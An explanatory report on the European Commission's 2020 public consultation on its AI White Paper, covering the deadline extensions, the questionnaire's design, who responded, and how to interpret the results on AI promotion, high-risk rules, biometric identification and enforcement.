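# The European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper: timetable and questionnaire

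## How the consultation was launched and twice extended

The European Commission opened its public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) on 19 February 2020. It first set a closing date of 19 May, then extended it to 31 May and later to 14 June. Anyone inside or outside the European Union could comment on the Commission's plans for promoting and regulating AI by filling in a three-section online questionnaire, and could upload a longer document with it.

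The Commission is the EU's executive, and in most fields only it can propose EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend and adopt the proposal. A white paper comes before a proposal. It describes a problem and sets out what the Commission might do about it, but contains no draft legal text and binds no one. In an open public consultation, the Commission puts a document and a set of questions online for a fixed period, and anyone can reply. Officials use the replies, alongside studies and meetings, in an impact assessment, which compares the policy options and their likely effects. The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board must approve that assessment before the Commission can adopt a proposal. People who answered in the spring of 2020 were therefore commenting on options, before there was a draft law to read.

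The European Commission already planned to follow the White Paper with legislation. Its *Annex I* (2020), a list of planned initiatives that leaked in April with officials' remarks beside the entries, schedules the legislative follow-up for the last quarter of 2020.

### The White Paper and the report that came with it

Two documents were open for comment. The main one was the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), COM(2020) 65. The other was a report on the safety and liability implications of AI, the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network) and robotics, COM(2020) 64. The Commission presented both in a press release, *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), as part of a larger package that also included a general digital strategy and a data strategy. It was collecting views on the data strategy separately. Commission President Ursula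 von der Leyen had promised to start a debate on "human and ethical" AI within 100 days of taking office.

The first half of the White Paper, on what the Commission called an "ecosystem of excellence", proposed measures to support AI research, skills, investment and use. These included a new partnership with industry on AI, data and robotics, as well as a round of talks with healthcare bodies, rural administrations and operators of public services about adopting the technology.

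The White Paper's second half, on an "ecosystem of trust", sets out the options for regulation. AI developers were already subject to EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety. But the European Commission thought the opacity of many AI systems made those laws harder to apply and enforce, since a person who suspects discrimination may be unable to find out how a decision was made. The Commission also worried that differing national schemes could split the single market. Denmark had already launched a prototype data ethics seal, and Malta a voluntary certification scheme. The Commission preferred to place binding requirements on high-risk applications, meaning uses in a risky sector that are also likely to create significant risks themselves. Other systems could carry a voluntary label. The paper did not cover military AI.

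The safety and liability report dealt with a narrower body of law. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Presents Strategies for Data and AI*, a summary from the time of the launch, it covered how connectivity, autonomy, opacity, software and long supply chains strain the EU's product safety regime. The White Paper uses self-driving cars to illustrate the liability problem. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product, but someone injured by a self-driving car may struggle to prove that the car was defective or that the defect caused the injury.

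### The Commission's rules for consulting the public

The EU treaties oblige the European Commission to consult widely before it proposes legislation. The rules in force in 2020 were its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2017), an internal manual whose main provisions are mandatory for officials unless they obtain an exemption. They require a public consultation to stay open for at least 12 weeks. The Commission raised this minimum from eight weeks in 2012 to strengthen the voice of citizens and stakeholders, and 12 weeks remained the standard period in a later edition of the guidance, *Stakeholder consultation* (2023).

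The 12-week rule applies to green papers (discussion papers that usually come earlier and commit the Commission to less), communications that the Commission issues to start a consultation, and any initiative with an impact assessment. It does not name white papers, but the planned AI legislation fell into the last category, so 12 weeks, or 84 days, is the fair standard for the consultation's length.

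| Closing date | Date of the change | Days after launch | Days beyond the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2020 | set at launch, 19 February | 90 | 6 |
| 31 May 2020 | by 26 February | 102 | 18 |
| 14 June 2020 | by 20 April | 116 | 32 |

The first deadline fell six days after the twelve-week minimum ended on 13 May, so the Commission did not need either extension to comply with that rule. Under the manual's looser standard, people should also have sufficient time to plan and write a reply, and a count of days is a poor test of that in the spring of 2020. Of the original 90 days, 69 came after 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

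The Commission must offer consultations on the priority initiatives of its annual work programme in every official EU language. Other consultations must be available in at least English, French and German. The White Paper was a priority initiative, so the stricter rule applied, but the questionnaire, the European Commission's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, has links to versions in only 23 of the 24 official languages. Irish is missing, although respondents could select "Gaelic" as the language of their contribution.

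The Commission must also publish the replies it receives, with or without the respondent's name, and the form let respondents choose which. Those who ticked "anonymous" agreed to the release of their answers, country and respondent type, while those who ticked "public" also allowed the Commission to release their name and their organisation's details.

People who answer a public consultation select themselves, and the European Commission warned its officials in the manual that ratios drawn from such replies "can generate a false perception of representativeness". It advised officials who needed representative figures to commission a survey instead.

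### From 19 May to 31 May

The original deadline of 19 May 2020 is now found mainly in notices published by third parties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, gave that date when it announced the consultation on launch day in *EU Commission Seeks Public Comment on AI Plan* (2020). De Muyter (2020), a lawyer at the firm Jones Day, gave the same date that week in *EU Unveils Roadmap For Single Digital Market For Data And AI*.

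The Commission's own pages are a less reliable guide, because staff later edited them. The press release is dated 19 February, but its deadline of 31 May is a later change, marked by an asterisk and a note at the foot of the page that reads "modified 26/02/2020, 12:20". The European Commission's consultation page for the White Paper (2020) could mislead readers in the same way, since it gives a publication date of 19 February and a closing date of 14 June. Only the note on the press release ties the first extension to a particular week, placing it within seven days of the launch. A copy of the questionnaire on the website of the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists is consistent with this, as it has 10 March in its file name and also gives 31 May as the last day.

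The Commission does not appear to have given a reason for this first extension. It may well have wanted to align the deadline with that of its data strategy, which it had published on the same day as the White Paper and for many of the same readers. De Muyter's article gives 31 May as the closing date for comments on the data strategy, and the 12-day extension moved the AI deadline to that date. The pandemic is an unlikely reason, because on 26 February the pandemic declaration was still two weeks away and most of Europe was working normally.

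### From 31 May to 14 June

By late March, accounts conflicted on whether the pandemic would delay the consultation. On 25 March the International Institute of Communications' *EU to rethink digital strategy* (2020) relayed a Financial Times report that the Commission would probably extend the consultation beyond the end of May. Khalili's *Pandemic forces EU to rethink new AI strategy* drew on the same report but gave the official position as keeping to the original timetable.

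Irina Orssich, who led an AI team at DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, addressed the question on the day the Institute's summary appeared. She was speaking at a webinar held by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. According to Chivot's *Event Recap*, she said the Commission did not at that point foresee an extension beyond 31 May, but that this could change with the course of the crisis. She still expected proposals for a regulatory framework in December, after hearings, targeted consultations with experts and a large public event in mid-September.

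Others were less sure that the date would stay the same. Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, told its members at about this time that consultations, including the one on AI, would "certainly be delayed". Wired-Gov's trade bulletin of 30 March, *EU tech agenda during the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), reported that the AI and data consultations were on track "for now", but that the Commission had postponed its consultation on the Digital Services Act, a planned law for online platforms.

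The Commission was also receiving requests for more time. On 30 March, Huitema (2020) wrote on behalf of Europe's car manufacturers to ask the Commission's Secretary-General to postpone all consultations affecting the industry by at least two months. The letter does not mention the AI consultation by name, and nothing links it directly to what followed. Huitema explained why the lockdown made it hard to respond to consultations. A trade association has to gather its members' expert views and merge them into a single reply. With factories shut and regulatory staff on short-time work, the association could not do that, and its member companies could not reply individually either. Huitema also noted that the Commission had already moved several deadlines case by case, and asked for a general policy instead.

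The Commission decided in April to extend the AI consultation. A notice dated 15 April from the electronics industry association AENEAS, *A strategy for Europe fit for the digital age* (2020), still gave 31 May as the deadline for both the AI and the data consultation. On 20 April the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported the new deadline in *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020). The Commission probably made the decision between those two dates, although the AENEAS notice repeats so much of the Commission's February press release that AENEAS may not have checked the deadline again.

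The only reason on record also comes from Agence Europe, which reported that the Commission wanted to give stakeholders more time to respond. The report is a few lines long and does not mention the pandemic, and no notice from the Commission appears to survive. Stakeholders very likely needed the time because of the pandemic, given what officials and industry had been saying for a month. This is still an inference, but a much safer one than it would be for February.

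The extra fortnight applied only to the AI consultation, so its deadline no longer matched that of the data consultation, as it had since February. On 27 May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) reminded clients that the data consultation would close on 31 May and the AI consultation on 14 June.

On that same day the European Commission adopted something close to the general policy that the car makers had wanted. In its *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020), it acknowledged that the crisis "has made it harder for people to have their say" and undertook to lengthen consultations by up to six weeks, where possible, for initiatives due in 2020 or early 2021. This came more than a month after the AI extension, so it cannot have been the reason for it. However, the policy did cover the planned AI law, and the consultation still had 18 days to run. A full six-week extension from 31 May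 would have kept it open until 12 July. The Commission did not change the closing date. A copy of the form printed on 9 June by ACT (2020), a trade group for app developers, still gives 14 June as the last day.

The legislation was delayed longer than the consultation. In the list that leaked in April, officials had noted that the main AI proposal could move to the first quarter of 2021, "but preferably not later". The adjusted programme made that delay official, and the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU Adjusted 2020 Work Programme* (2020), puts it at three months. Because the proposal was no longer due in December, two more weeks of replies would have caused the Commission's drafters very little difficulty.

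## How the form worked and what it asked about promoting AI

People replied through the Commission's online survey portal, which required an account. According to EDRi's *Public consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"*, an answering guide from a European network of digital rights groups, an individual needed 10 to 30 minutes for the whole form. That may be right for someone using the guide, but someone working from the White Paper would have needed longer, because the questions cite it by section number and often reduce its proposals to a label such as "Skills" or "Focus on SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises).

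### Filling in the form

The first fields covered the respondent, starting with the language of the contribution. The European Commission later reported feedback in all EU languages, although the form had no Irish version. Respondents classified themselves as one of eleven types, including EU citizen, non-EU citizen, business association, company, trade union and public authority. Organisations also had fields for their size, in four bands from micro (1 to 9 employees) to large (250 or more), and for their number in the transparency register, a voluntary database of organisations that try to influence EU decisions. The blank form has a field for geographical scope, but the copy that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) completed does not, so the field probably appeared only for public authorities.

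The Commission withheld the organisation's name, size and register number if a respondent chose to stay anonymous. Readers can see that an anonymous reply came from a company in Germany, for example, but not whether the company was a start-up or a multinational.

For most of the remaining questions, people chose among options on the form. There were also 18 free-text questions, 16 of which had a limit of 500 characters, or about 80 words. The European Commission gave no limit for the other two, which concern conditions for biometric identification and the AI applications that call for different national liability rules. EDRi was therefore slightly wrong to tell its readers that the limit applied to every box. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, counted 6,667 answers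 to the 18 questions, about five and a half per completed form.

On the last page of the form, respondents could upload a document of up to 1 MB to add to their answers. Renda and colleagues found that 422 respondents, roughly a third, submitted a position paper this way. The form referred to "a document", but the portal must have accepted more than one per respondent, since the researchers counted 462 PDF files.

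### Three sections and 42 closed items

Each section of the questionnaire follows one source. The form contains 42 closed items, counting each row of a rating grid as one item.

| Section | Source | Ratings | Choice questions | Free-text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ecosystem of excellence | White Paper, chapter 4 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Ecosystem of trust | White Paper, chapter 5 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
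| 3. Safety and liability | Safety and liability report | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 32 | 10 | 18 |

Nearly half of the closed items, 20 in all, are about promoting AI. Respondents rate the importance of each from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), or choose "No opinion". A respondent who thought a proposal would do harm could only give it a 1, which is also the natural rating from someone who thought it trivial. EDRi faced this problem with two of the Commission's proposals, and advised its readers to give them a 1 "to signal a need for caution".

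EDRi also objected that the section as a whole was biased towards market, economic and industrial policy. The bias comes largely from the White Paper, because chapter 4 lists industrial policy measures and the Commission was asking for views on them. But the Commission could also have asked whether, or under what conditions, governments should promote AI. Respondents could raise those points only in the text boxes.

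Other respondents were happier with the form. In *Regulating AI as a pervasive technology*, Bryson (2020), a professor of technology and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, thanked the Commission for "an excellent questionnaire". She gave no reasons and broadly liked the White Paper too, so her praise is hard to weigh against EDRi's specific complaint. She also needed a long separate document for much of what she wanted to say. Some of it concerned parts of the White Paper that the Commission hadn't asked about, such as the paper's optimism about quantum computing, which Bryson thought would use a great deal of energy.

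### Who replied and how to read the percentages

The Commission received 1,215 replies to the questionnaire. In its summary report of July 2020 it merged the eleven respondent types into six groups.

| Group | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Business | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
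| Other | 72 | 6% |

In *Commission*, a news item for the legal journal eucrim, Wahl (2020) gives a higher total of more than 1,250 contributions. The extra contributions were probably written input sent without a completed questionnaire.

Respondents selected themselves, so the overall percentages depend on who replied. Each reply counted once, whether it came from a student or a federation with thousands of members. If half as many citizens had replied, the business share would have risen from 29% to 35%, and the totals would have changed on every question where citizens and businesses disagreed.

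Respondents could also skip the policy questions. On the blank form, the asterisks that mark compulsory fields appear only in the opening part about the respondent. Each percentage is therefore based on the number of people who answered that question, which could be at most 1,215. According to EDRi, the form showed the question about the White Paper's method for identifying high-risk applications only to people who had just agreed that new requirements should be limited to such applications, so the people most likely to object to the method never saw it.

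The reported level of support can also depend on whether "No opinion" answers are counted. Suppose 1,000 people answer an item, 600 of them favourably, and 100 choose "No opinion". Support is 60% if the total includes those 100 and 67% if it excludes them.

The headline figures for the rating questions combine points 4 and 5 of the scale as "(very) important". The figures are easy to compare but don't show how strongly people felt, since an item would score 100% whether everyone rated it 4 or everyone rated it 5.

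### EDRi's answering guide

EDRi's guide for people replying as individuals went through the form question by question, suggesting ratings and arguments. Campaign groups and trade associations have long organised replies to consultations, and doing so is legitimate. A trade association typically merges its members' views into one reply, while a guide like EDRi's can produce many similar replies.

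In the first section, EDRi recommended a 1 for every item that involved promoting AI or working with companies: partnership with the private sector, adoption by the public sector, uptake by business and the public sector, a public-private partnership for research, and raising small firms' awareness of AI's benefits. It had no preferred answer on most other items. For the mandatory requirements in the second section, EDRi's guide mistakenly described the scale as 1 to 6 and recommended a 6 for "very important". The scale stopped at 5, and the sixth column was "No opinion".

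The guide is evidence that at least one organisation tried to shape individual replies, and of which answers it wanted, but not of how many people followed it. A citizen who gave private partnerships a 1 may have followed EDRi's guide or reached the same view alone. The European Commission released all the replies, so a researcher could search them for EDRi's exact combination of ratings, although a match would not prove that the person had used the guide.

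EDRi's guide may have shifted the results slightly, but it is very unlikely to have produced the gap in support between the two research measures. In the Commission's results, 86% of respondents rated a network of existing research centres important or very important, against 64% for a new "lighthouse" centre. EDRi suggested a 4 for the network, which counts as support, and a 3 for the lighthouse centre, which does not, so everyone who took this advice widened the gap. If about 1,200 people rated each measure, the 22-point gap amounts to some 264 people. For the guide to account for all of it, a number equal to about two thirds of the citizens who replied would have had to follow it. Fifty followers would have lowered the lighthouse centre's figure by just under three points.

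### The six actions

The first grid listed six actions from chapter 4 of the White Paper: working with member states, focusing the efforts of the research and innovation community, skills, a focus on SMEs, partnership with the private sector, and promoting the adoption of AI by the public sector. Ninety percent of respondents supported the action on skills.

It is difficult to say which measures those respondents supported, because the skills section of the White Paper covered several. The European Commission had proposed networks of universities that would offer leading master's programmes in AI. The section also mentions retraining the workforce, improving regulators' understanding of AI, teaching about AI at all levels of education and bringing more women into the field. A university hoping for a new master's programme and a trade union hoping for retraining could both tick 5. AmCham EU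 specified what it wanted in the text box under the grid, asking for a focus on upskilling and reskilling workers.

The six actions correspond to parts A to F of the chapter, which also has a part G, on access to data and computing infrastructure, and a part H, on international cooperation. The Commission left G and H out of the grid, probably for the clerical reason that only parts A to F contain numbered actions. Part G is still substantial. In it, the Commission refers to more than €4 billion it had proposed for high-performance and quantum computing, cloud services and related infrastructure. In part H, it commits to working with like-minded countries and challenging undue restrictions on data flows in trade negotiations.

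The next grid listed data again, as one of the areas for coordination, but respondents could not rate international cooperation or investment in computing anywhere in the section. Bryson wrote about both in her separate document, which could not affect the percentages. She argued that the White Paper overstated the importance of data to AI, that computing power mattered more, and that Europe needed to build its own equivalent of the large technology companies' resources. She also wanted the EU to concentrate on cooperation with Africa.

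### Coordination with member states

The second grid was about the Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of some 70 joint actions that the Commission and the member states had agreed in December 2018. The Commission intended to propose a revised plan by the end of 2020, taking the results of the consultation into account, so these ratings had a more definite purpose than most. Respondents judged how important it was to align policies in six areas:

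- excellence in research
- world-reference testing facilities
- uptake of AI by business and the public sector
- financing for start-ups
- skills and training programmes
- the European data space, a planned common market for data

The White Paper lists the plan's key areas as research, investment, market uptake, skills and talent, data, and international cooperation. The grid follows this list closely but replaces international cooperation with testing facilities. The White Paper also suggests that the revised plan could treat social and environmental well-being as a key principle, but the grid has no row for that either. Bryson thought the plan must cover it, and EDRi wanted a section on human rights and democratic oversight.

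The row on uptake combines business and the public sector. EDRi objected mainly to AI in public services such as welfare and healthcare, where a faulty system can cut people off from essential help. Someone who shared that worry but was content for manufacturers to use AI had to give one rating for both. The Commission's grid of six actions had a separate row for the public sector but none for business uptake, so AmCham EU wrote in the text box that private-sector uptake should be "another top priority".

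### A new research centre or a network of existing ones

The third grid was short, with rows for a lighthouse research centre, a network of existing centres and a public-private partnership for industrial research. The lack of any trade-off between items matters most here, because budgets are limited and money for a new institution may be money that existing ones do not get. Respondents rated each measure separately and could give all three a 5. Many evidently rated more than one highly. If the same people rated both the network (86% important or very important) and the lighthouse centre (64%), at least half of them must have put both in those categories, because the two shares add up to 150%.

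The 22-point gap is still decent evidence that respondents as a group were warier of a new lighthouse centre than of the network. The network came out ahead even though the form described it plainly and called the centre "world class and able to attract the best minds". But 64% is a majority in favour of the centre, and it is little guide to what respondents would have chosen if they could have had only one.

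The written replies give reasons for the wariness. AmCham EU, which submitted its form on the closing day, argued that a new centre would draw funding and skills away from existing centres, and that the Commission should support those instead. But the White Paper presents the lighthouse centre as a way to coordinate Europe's scattered research efforts, none of which was large enough to compete with the leading institutes elsewhere. Bryson disputed that premise. She saw having many different centres as a source of innovation that was worth the extra coordination, and warned the Commission not to trust pressure to consolidate. So a low rating for the lighthouse centre could reflect a worry about budgets like AmCham EU's, which more money would address, or a belief in diversity like Bryson's, which would need a different response.

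### The tasks of digital innovation hubs

The last grid concerned digital innovation hubs, local centres that help businesses to adopt digital technology. The Commission planned to ensure that each member state had at least one hub highly specialised in AI. It asked how important five tasks would be for such hubs in their work with SMEs, but not whether the plan itself was a good idea. The tasks were raising awareness of AI's potential benefits, giving access to testing facilities, transferring knowledge and expertise, supporting partnerships with larger firms and universities, and providing information about equity financing for start-ups.

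A small firm would be glad to have any of these five services, so it is hard to see why many people would rate any of them unimportant. It might have been more informative to ask which task a hub with a small staff should take on first. The financing row was particularly narrow. In the White Paper, the Commission announced a €100 million pilot scheme to invest in AI companies, which it intended to expand from 2021. In this grid, respondents could rate only the provision of information about such financing. They had to give their view on the money itself under start-up financing in the grid on coordination, which does not mention the scheme.

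Another gap, according to EDRi, was that none of the five tasks involved helping small firms comply with the law. EDRi suggested using the text box to argue that small companies should not be exempt from fundamental rights standards. Its example was Clearview AI, a start-up that had gathered photographs from the internet without people's consent to build a face recognition database for law enforcement agencies.

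## The questions on regulating AI

The second section of the form covered people's worries about AI, whether the law needed to change, which systems new rules should apply to, what those rules should require and how authorities should enforce them.

### Six concerns

Respondents rated six concerns about AI from 1 to 5: that it may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, lead to discriminatory outcomes, take actions that nobody can explain, or make it harder for people who suffer harm to obtain compensation, and that it "is not always accurate". According to the Commission's summary report, 90% rated the concern about fundamental rights important or very important, and 87% the concern about discrimination. The two overlap because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so someone worried about biased recruitment software could reasonably rate both as important.

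ACT, the app developers' association, complained in the text box that the question was "framed negatively", since AI could endanger safety but could also greatly improve it. The criticism is fair. Few people would deny that AI "may" do any of these things, and the ratings show how much a problem would matter to respondents, not how likely they thought it was. A respondent who expected AI to make roads much safer could still give the safety concern a 5.

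Respondents also raised concerns missing from the list. Eurosmart (2020), a trade body for the digital security industry, added cyber-attacks on AI systems. The EDRi network's reply, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, added collective harms that neither data protection nor anti-discrimination law addresses.

### Whether existing law was enough

The Commission then asked whether existing EU law could deal with these concerns and, if not, whether AI needed specific new rules. About 42% chose "There is a need for a new legislation", 33% "Current legislation may have some gaps" and 3% "Current legislation is fully sufficient". The rest chose "Other" or had no opinion.

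The summary report presented the 33% as people who thought the law needed to be modified, but the option they ticked was weaker than that. Regulators can sometimes deal with a gap in the law by issuing guidance or improving enforcement, without any amendment. AmCham EU wrote that existing legislation would often be sufficient but might need "further clarification/guidelines". Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights group and EDRi member, wanted the Commission and member states to make sure authorities complied with existing law on policing and border control.

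The summary report's reading has some basis, because some of the gaps the White Paper describes would be hard to close without legislation. For example, general EU product safety law does not in principle apply to services, including health and financial services based on AI. Many of the 33% may well have wanted amendments, but the answers don't show how many, so the two figures can't be added together to conclude that 75% wanted legislation. However, the 42% may understate support for new legislation, because some respondents who wanted it ticked "Other", as EDRi did when it pointed out that current law does not prohibit AI discrimination on grounds such as financial status.

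### Limiting new duties to high-risk applications

The Commission then asked those who thought new rules necessary whether compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. Of the roughly 1,150 people who answered, 42.5% said yes and about 30% said no. A "no" could come from someone who wanted requirements for every AI system or from someone who wanted no new requirements.

Answers from business and civil society overlapped on this question. The German Banking Industry Committee, the joint body of the country's banking associations, asked in its *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for higher requirements for high-risk systems and minimum standards for the rest. Eurosmart wanted compulsory minimum requirements on safety, security and ethics for all AI. EDRi called for a fundamental rights impact assessment for every use, with the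 burden of proof on the developer or user of the system. Homo Digitalis proposed banning high-risk uses and giving people legal remedies against the others. ACT said its answer depended on how the Commission defined high risk.

### The two-test definition

The White Paper generally classes an AI application as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use are risky. The law would list all the risky sectors, which might include healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. A hospital's appointment system would normally meet the condition on sector but not the one on use. The European Commission also proposed treating some uses as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment, uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from features such as their faces.

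In the questionnaire, the European Commission asked whether people agreed with the approach "proposed in Section 5.B of the White Paper". This reference was wrong, because Section 5.B is about adjusting existing law and the two tests are in Section 5.C.

Business critics mostly objected to classifying by sector. AmCham EU supported having two levels of risk, but wanted regulators to look at the specific use case rather than a broad class of applications. ACT argued that the risk depends on what people do with the information a system produces, and that it was unclear who would decide which uses were high-risk. Smaller firms may have been more open to a list of sectors, which is easier to check. Renda and colleagues found that two of the three small or medium-sized companies whose position papers discussed risk assessment expressly supported a sectoral approach.

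Civil society groups feared that the tests would miss threats to people's rights. EDRi wanted a definition based on rights and outcomes, not sectors. Homo Digitalis preferred a Council of Europe definition that also covers situations where a lack of alternatives makes a breach of human rights particularly likely. It said the Commission had left this criterion out. That is only partly true, because the White Paper's examples of risky uses include those with effects that people "cannot reasonably" avoid. But such a use would still have to be in a listed sector or fall under an exception.

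Some respondents questioned the risk categories. Bryson said that risk is continuous and can change quickly. She proposed making companies strictly liable for the damage they cause, but letting them limit that liability by demonstrating due diligence. Each company could then decide how much to invest in precautions. Godinho, Flores and Marques, law academics at Lusófona University in Porto, were concerned that a machine learning system might adapt so that it no longer fits its risk category. This objection is weaker against the sector test, because people choose the sector in which they use a system. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* called the tests clear and easy to understand, but warned that their simplicity could make some complex uses hard to classify.

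### Why only 449 people answered

The definition received 59% support, but only 449 of the 1,215 respondents answered the question. The summary report took the low number as a sign that people's opinions were unclear. Another possible explanation is that, as EDRi's guide said, only people who had said yes to limiting new duties saw the question.

Completed forms and published answers are more useful than the blank form, which is no help because it includes every conditional field, even the text boxes for people who tick "Other".

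| Respondent | Answer on limiting duties to high-risk applications | Question on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| EDRi | "Other" | Absent |
| ACT | "Other", judging by its completed text box | Absent |
| German Banking Industry Committee | "Other", judging by its completed text box | Absent |
| Homo Digitalis | Probably "No" or "Other", judging by its comments | Absent |
| Eurosmart | Probably "No", since it wanted duties for all AI | Absent |
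| AmCham EU | Probably "Yes", judging by its other comments | Present and answered |

The response counts are also consistent with the form showing the question only to people who said yes. If 42.5% of about 1,150 people said yes, roughly 490 would have seen the question, and the 449 replies would be a 92% response rate. If the form had also shown it to those who said no, more than 800 people would have seen it and nearly half would have skipped it. That would be odd, because the question had a "No opinion" option and about 95% of all respondents had answered the previous one.

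The filter is a much more likely explanation than widespread uncertainty, and EDRi's account, the replies and the arithmetic all support it. Six replies are too few to prove it, though, especially as the answers in three of them are inferred from their comments.

If this is correct, the 59% comes from the people most likely to approve of the definition. It represents about 265 respondents, or 22% of everyone who replied. The other 41% had accepted the principle behind the Commission's method but did not say yes to the method itself, though they did not necessarily oppose it. AmCham EU, for example, filled in the "Other" box under this question but began by saying that it supported the two-level approach.

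The position papers were less favourable. Renda and colleagues found that at least 74 of the 408 papers they analysed, or 18%, called the definition of high risk unclear or in need of improvement. At least 19 called the two-step approach inadequate. These are minimum figures because the researchers recorded no more than three main arguments from each paper. Some papers called the definition too broad and others too narrow, and at least six suggested a German scheme with five levels of risk. The criticism came from every type of respondent.

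The two results are compatible, since someone can accept the approach and still want a clearer definition. The 74 papers are better evidence of how widespread the doubts were, because anyone could criticise the definition in a position paper, including people who had not been shown the question. But the organisations that write them are not typical respondents either.

### Six mandatory requirements

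Respondents then rated six possible requirements. The form cited section 5.D of the White Paper as their source, but the two lists differ.

| White Paper, section 5.D | Questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Training data | The quality of training data sets |
| Data and record-keeping | The keeping of records and data |
| Information to be provided | Information on the purpose and nature of AI systems |
| Robustness and accuracy | Robustness and accuracy of AI systems |
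| Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Specific requirements for certain applications, such as remote biometric identification | Clear liability and safety rules |

The Commission probably dropped the last item in section 5.D because the next question covered biometric identification. The item that replaced it, which section 5.D had not listed as a requirement, received the highest score of the six, with 91% rating it important or very important.

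It also differs from the other five items, which are things that a developer or user of an AI system would have to do. Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. The word "clear" must have helped its rating too, since a company that wanted to limit its liability and a consumer group that wanted easier compensation could both give clear rules a 5. EDRi rated this item lower than human oversight, training data, records and information.

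Renda and colleagues found that human oversight came up most often in the position papers, with 109 mentions, followed by training data with 97. The counts don't measure support. Bryson, for instance, raised human oversight partly to warn about "moral crumple zones", where a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they could barely control. She also thought the White Paper's list of required documents should include program code, system specifications and architectural diagrams.

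### Biometric identification in public spaces

The Commission asked whether the use of biometric identification in public spaces needed further EU guidelines or regulation. Respondents could choose one of five positions or "No opinion".

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Never allow it in publicly accessible spaces | 28% |
| Do not use it until a specific EU guideline or law is in place | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases or under certain conditions | 15% |
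| Impose other special requirements | 4.5% |
| No further guidelines or regulations | 6.2% |
| No opinion | 17.1% |

These figures can be reported in two quite different ways. A campaigner could add the first two rows and report that 57% opposed any use for the time being. An industry group could add the second, third and fourth rows and report that 49% wanted EU rules or conditions, against 28% who wanted a permanent ban. The 29.2% in the second row count towards both totals, and their position is the hardest to interpret. Some may have hoped that the EU rules would eventually amount to a ban, while others may have been happy for the technology to be used as soon as the Commission issued a guideline.

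That option also described any use as an exception "to the current general prohibition". In a launch statement reproduced by ComplexDiscovery, the Commission had similarly said that EU rules generally prohibited remote identification by facial recognition, except in justified and proportionate cases with safeguards. Eurosmart explained the legal basis in its reply. Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, forbids the processing of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, but the same article contains exemptions. The form did not explain the prohibition, which might have surprised respondents who did not know the law. Eurosmart thought that proper implementation of the GDPR would keep facial recognition within justified limits.

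The options did not distinguish between users or purposes. A respondent who would let the police search for a missing child but not let a shop identify its customers had to choose "certain cases" and explain in the text box. The question also covered unspecified "other technologies which may be used in public spaces".

EDRi chose "never", arguing that remote identification would put public spaces under continuous surveillance. Homo Digitalis also called for a ban, and noted that a leaked draft of the White Paper had considered a temporary one. AmCham EU wanted to allow the technology, with guidance to give people confidence and specific requirements applying "only to high risk applications". The White Paper always treats remote biometric identification as high-risk, so that limit would have made little difference. The German Banking Industry Committee wanted proof that monitoring achieved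 results, and would accept only systems with an error rate close to zero.

Relatively few position papers asked for a moratorium. Renda and colleagues counted at least 19 in favour of a ban, seven in favour of a moratorium and 19 in favour of use under conditions. On the form, a ban and a moratorium had almost equal support. The numbers are small and the respondents differ, but the moratorium may have done well there partly because the form offered it as a ready-made compromise. Almost half of the papers in favour of a ban came from non-governmental organisations. Of the 34 business respondents who mentioned the subject, only one wanted a ban.

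### Voluntary labels

The White Paper suggested a voluntary label for systems that are not high-risk, to show that they met higher standards. Of the respondents, 50.5% thought a label would be "much" or "very much" useful, and 34% thought it would not. The questionnaire had no questions about what the label should certify, who should award it or what it should cost. Most of the written objections were about such details.

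Renda and colleagues found at least 21 position papers sceptical of labelling and eight explicitly in favour. At least 11 business associations and three smaller companies were sceptical, while most of the large companies that raised the subject tended to support a label. ACT argued that a label on top of existing law would favour companies that could afford to comply, which may explain the split by size. It also thought the technology was changing too fast for any label to stay current. AmCham EU accepted that a label might increase trust but called the proposal vague and asked who would oversee it.

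Homo Digitalis warned that without structural changes the label would be a marketing stunt for developers, and suggested that they instead give precise information about the AI techniques in their products. EDRi answered "Rather not" because it thought voluntary schemes helped companies avoid accountability. Eurosmart preferred compulsion because it wanted AI to come under CE marking, the mark that manufacturers must put on many products to show that they meet EU requirements.

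### Checks before and after sale

The section's last question was about the "best way" to ensure that AI is trustworthy, secure and respectful of European values. The main choice was between ex-ante assessment, before a system goes on the market, and ex-post enforcement by authorities afterwards.

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| A combination of ex-ante compliance and ex-post enforcement | 62% |
| Ex-ante assessment by an outside body | 28% |
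| Ex-ante self-assessment | 21% |
| Ex-post market surveillance | 3% |

These shares add up to 114%, even without "Other enforcement system" and "No opinion", so respondents must have been able to tick more than one box, although the question referred to a single best way. In its published reply, EDRi ticked both the combination and "Other enforcement system", as did Godinho, Flores and Marques in theirs. If nobody ticked more than two boxes, at least 14% must have ticked two.

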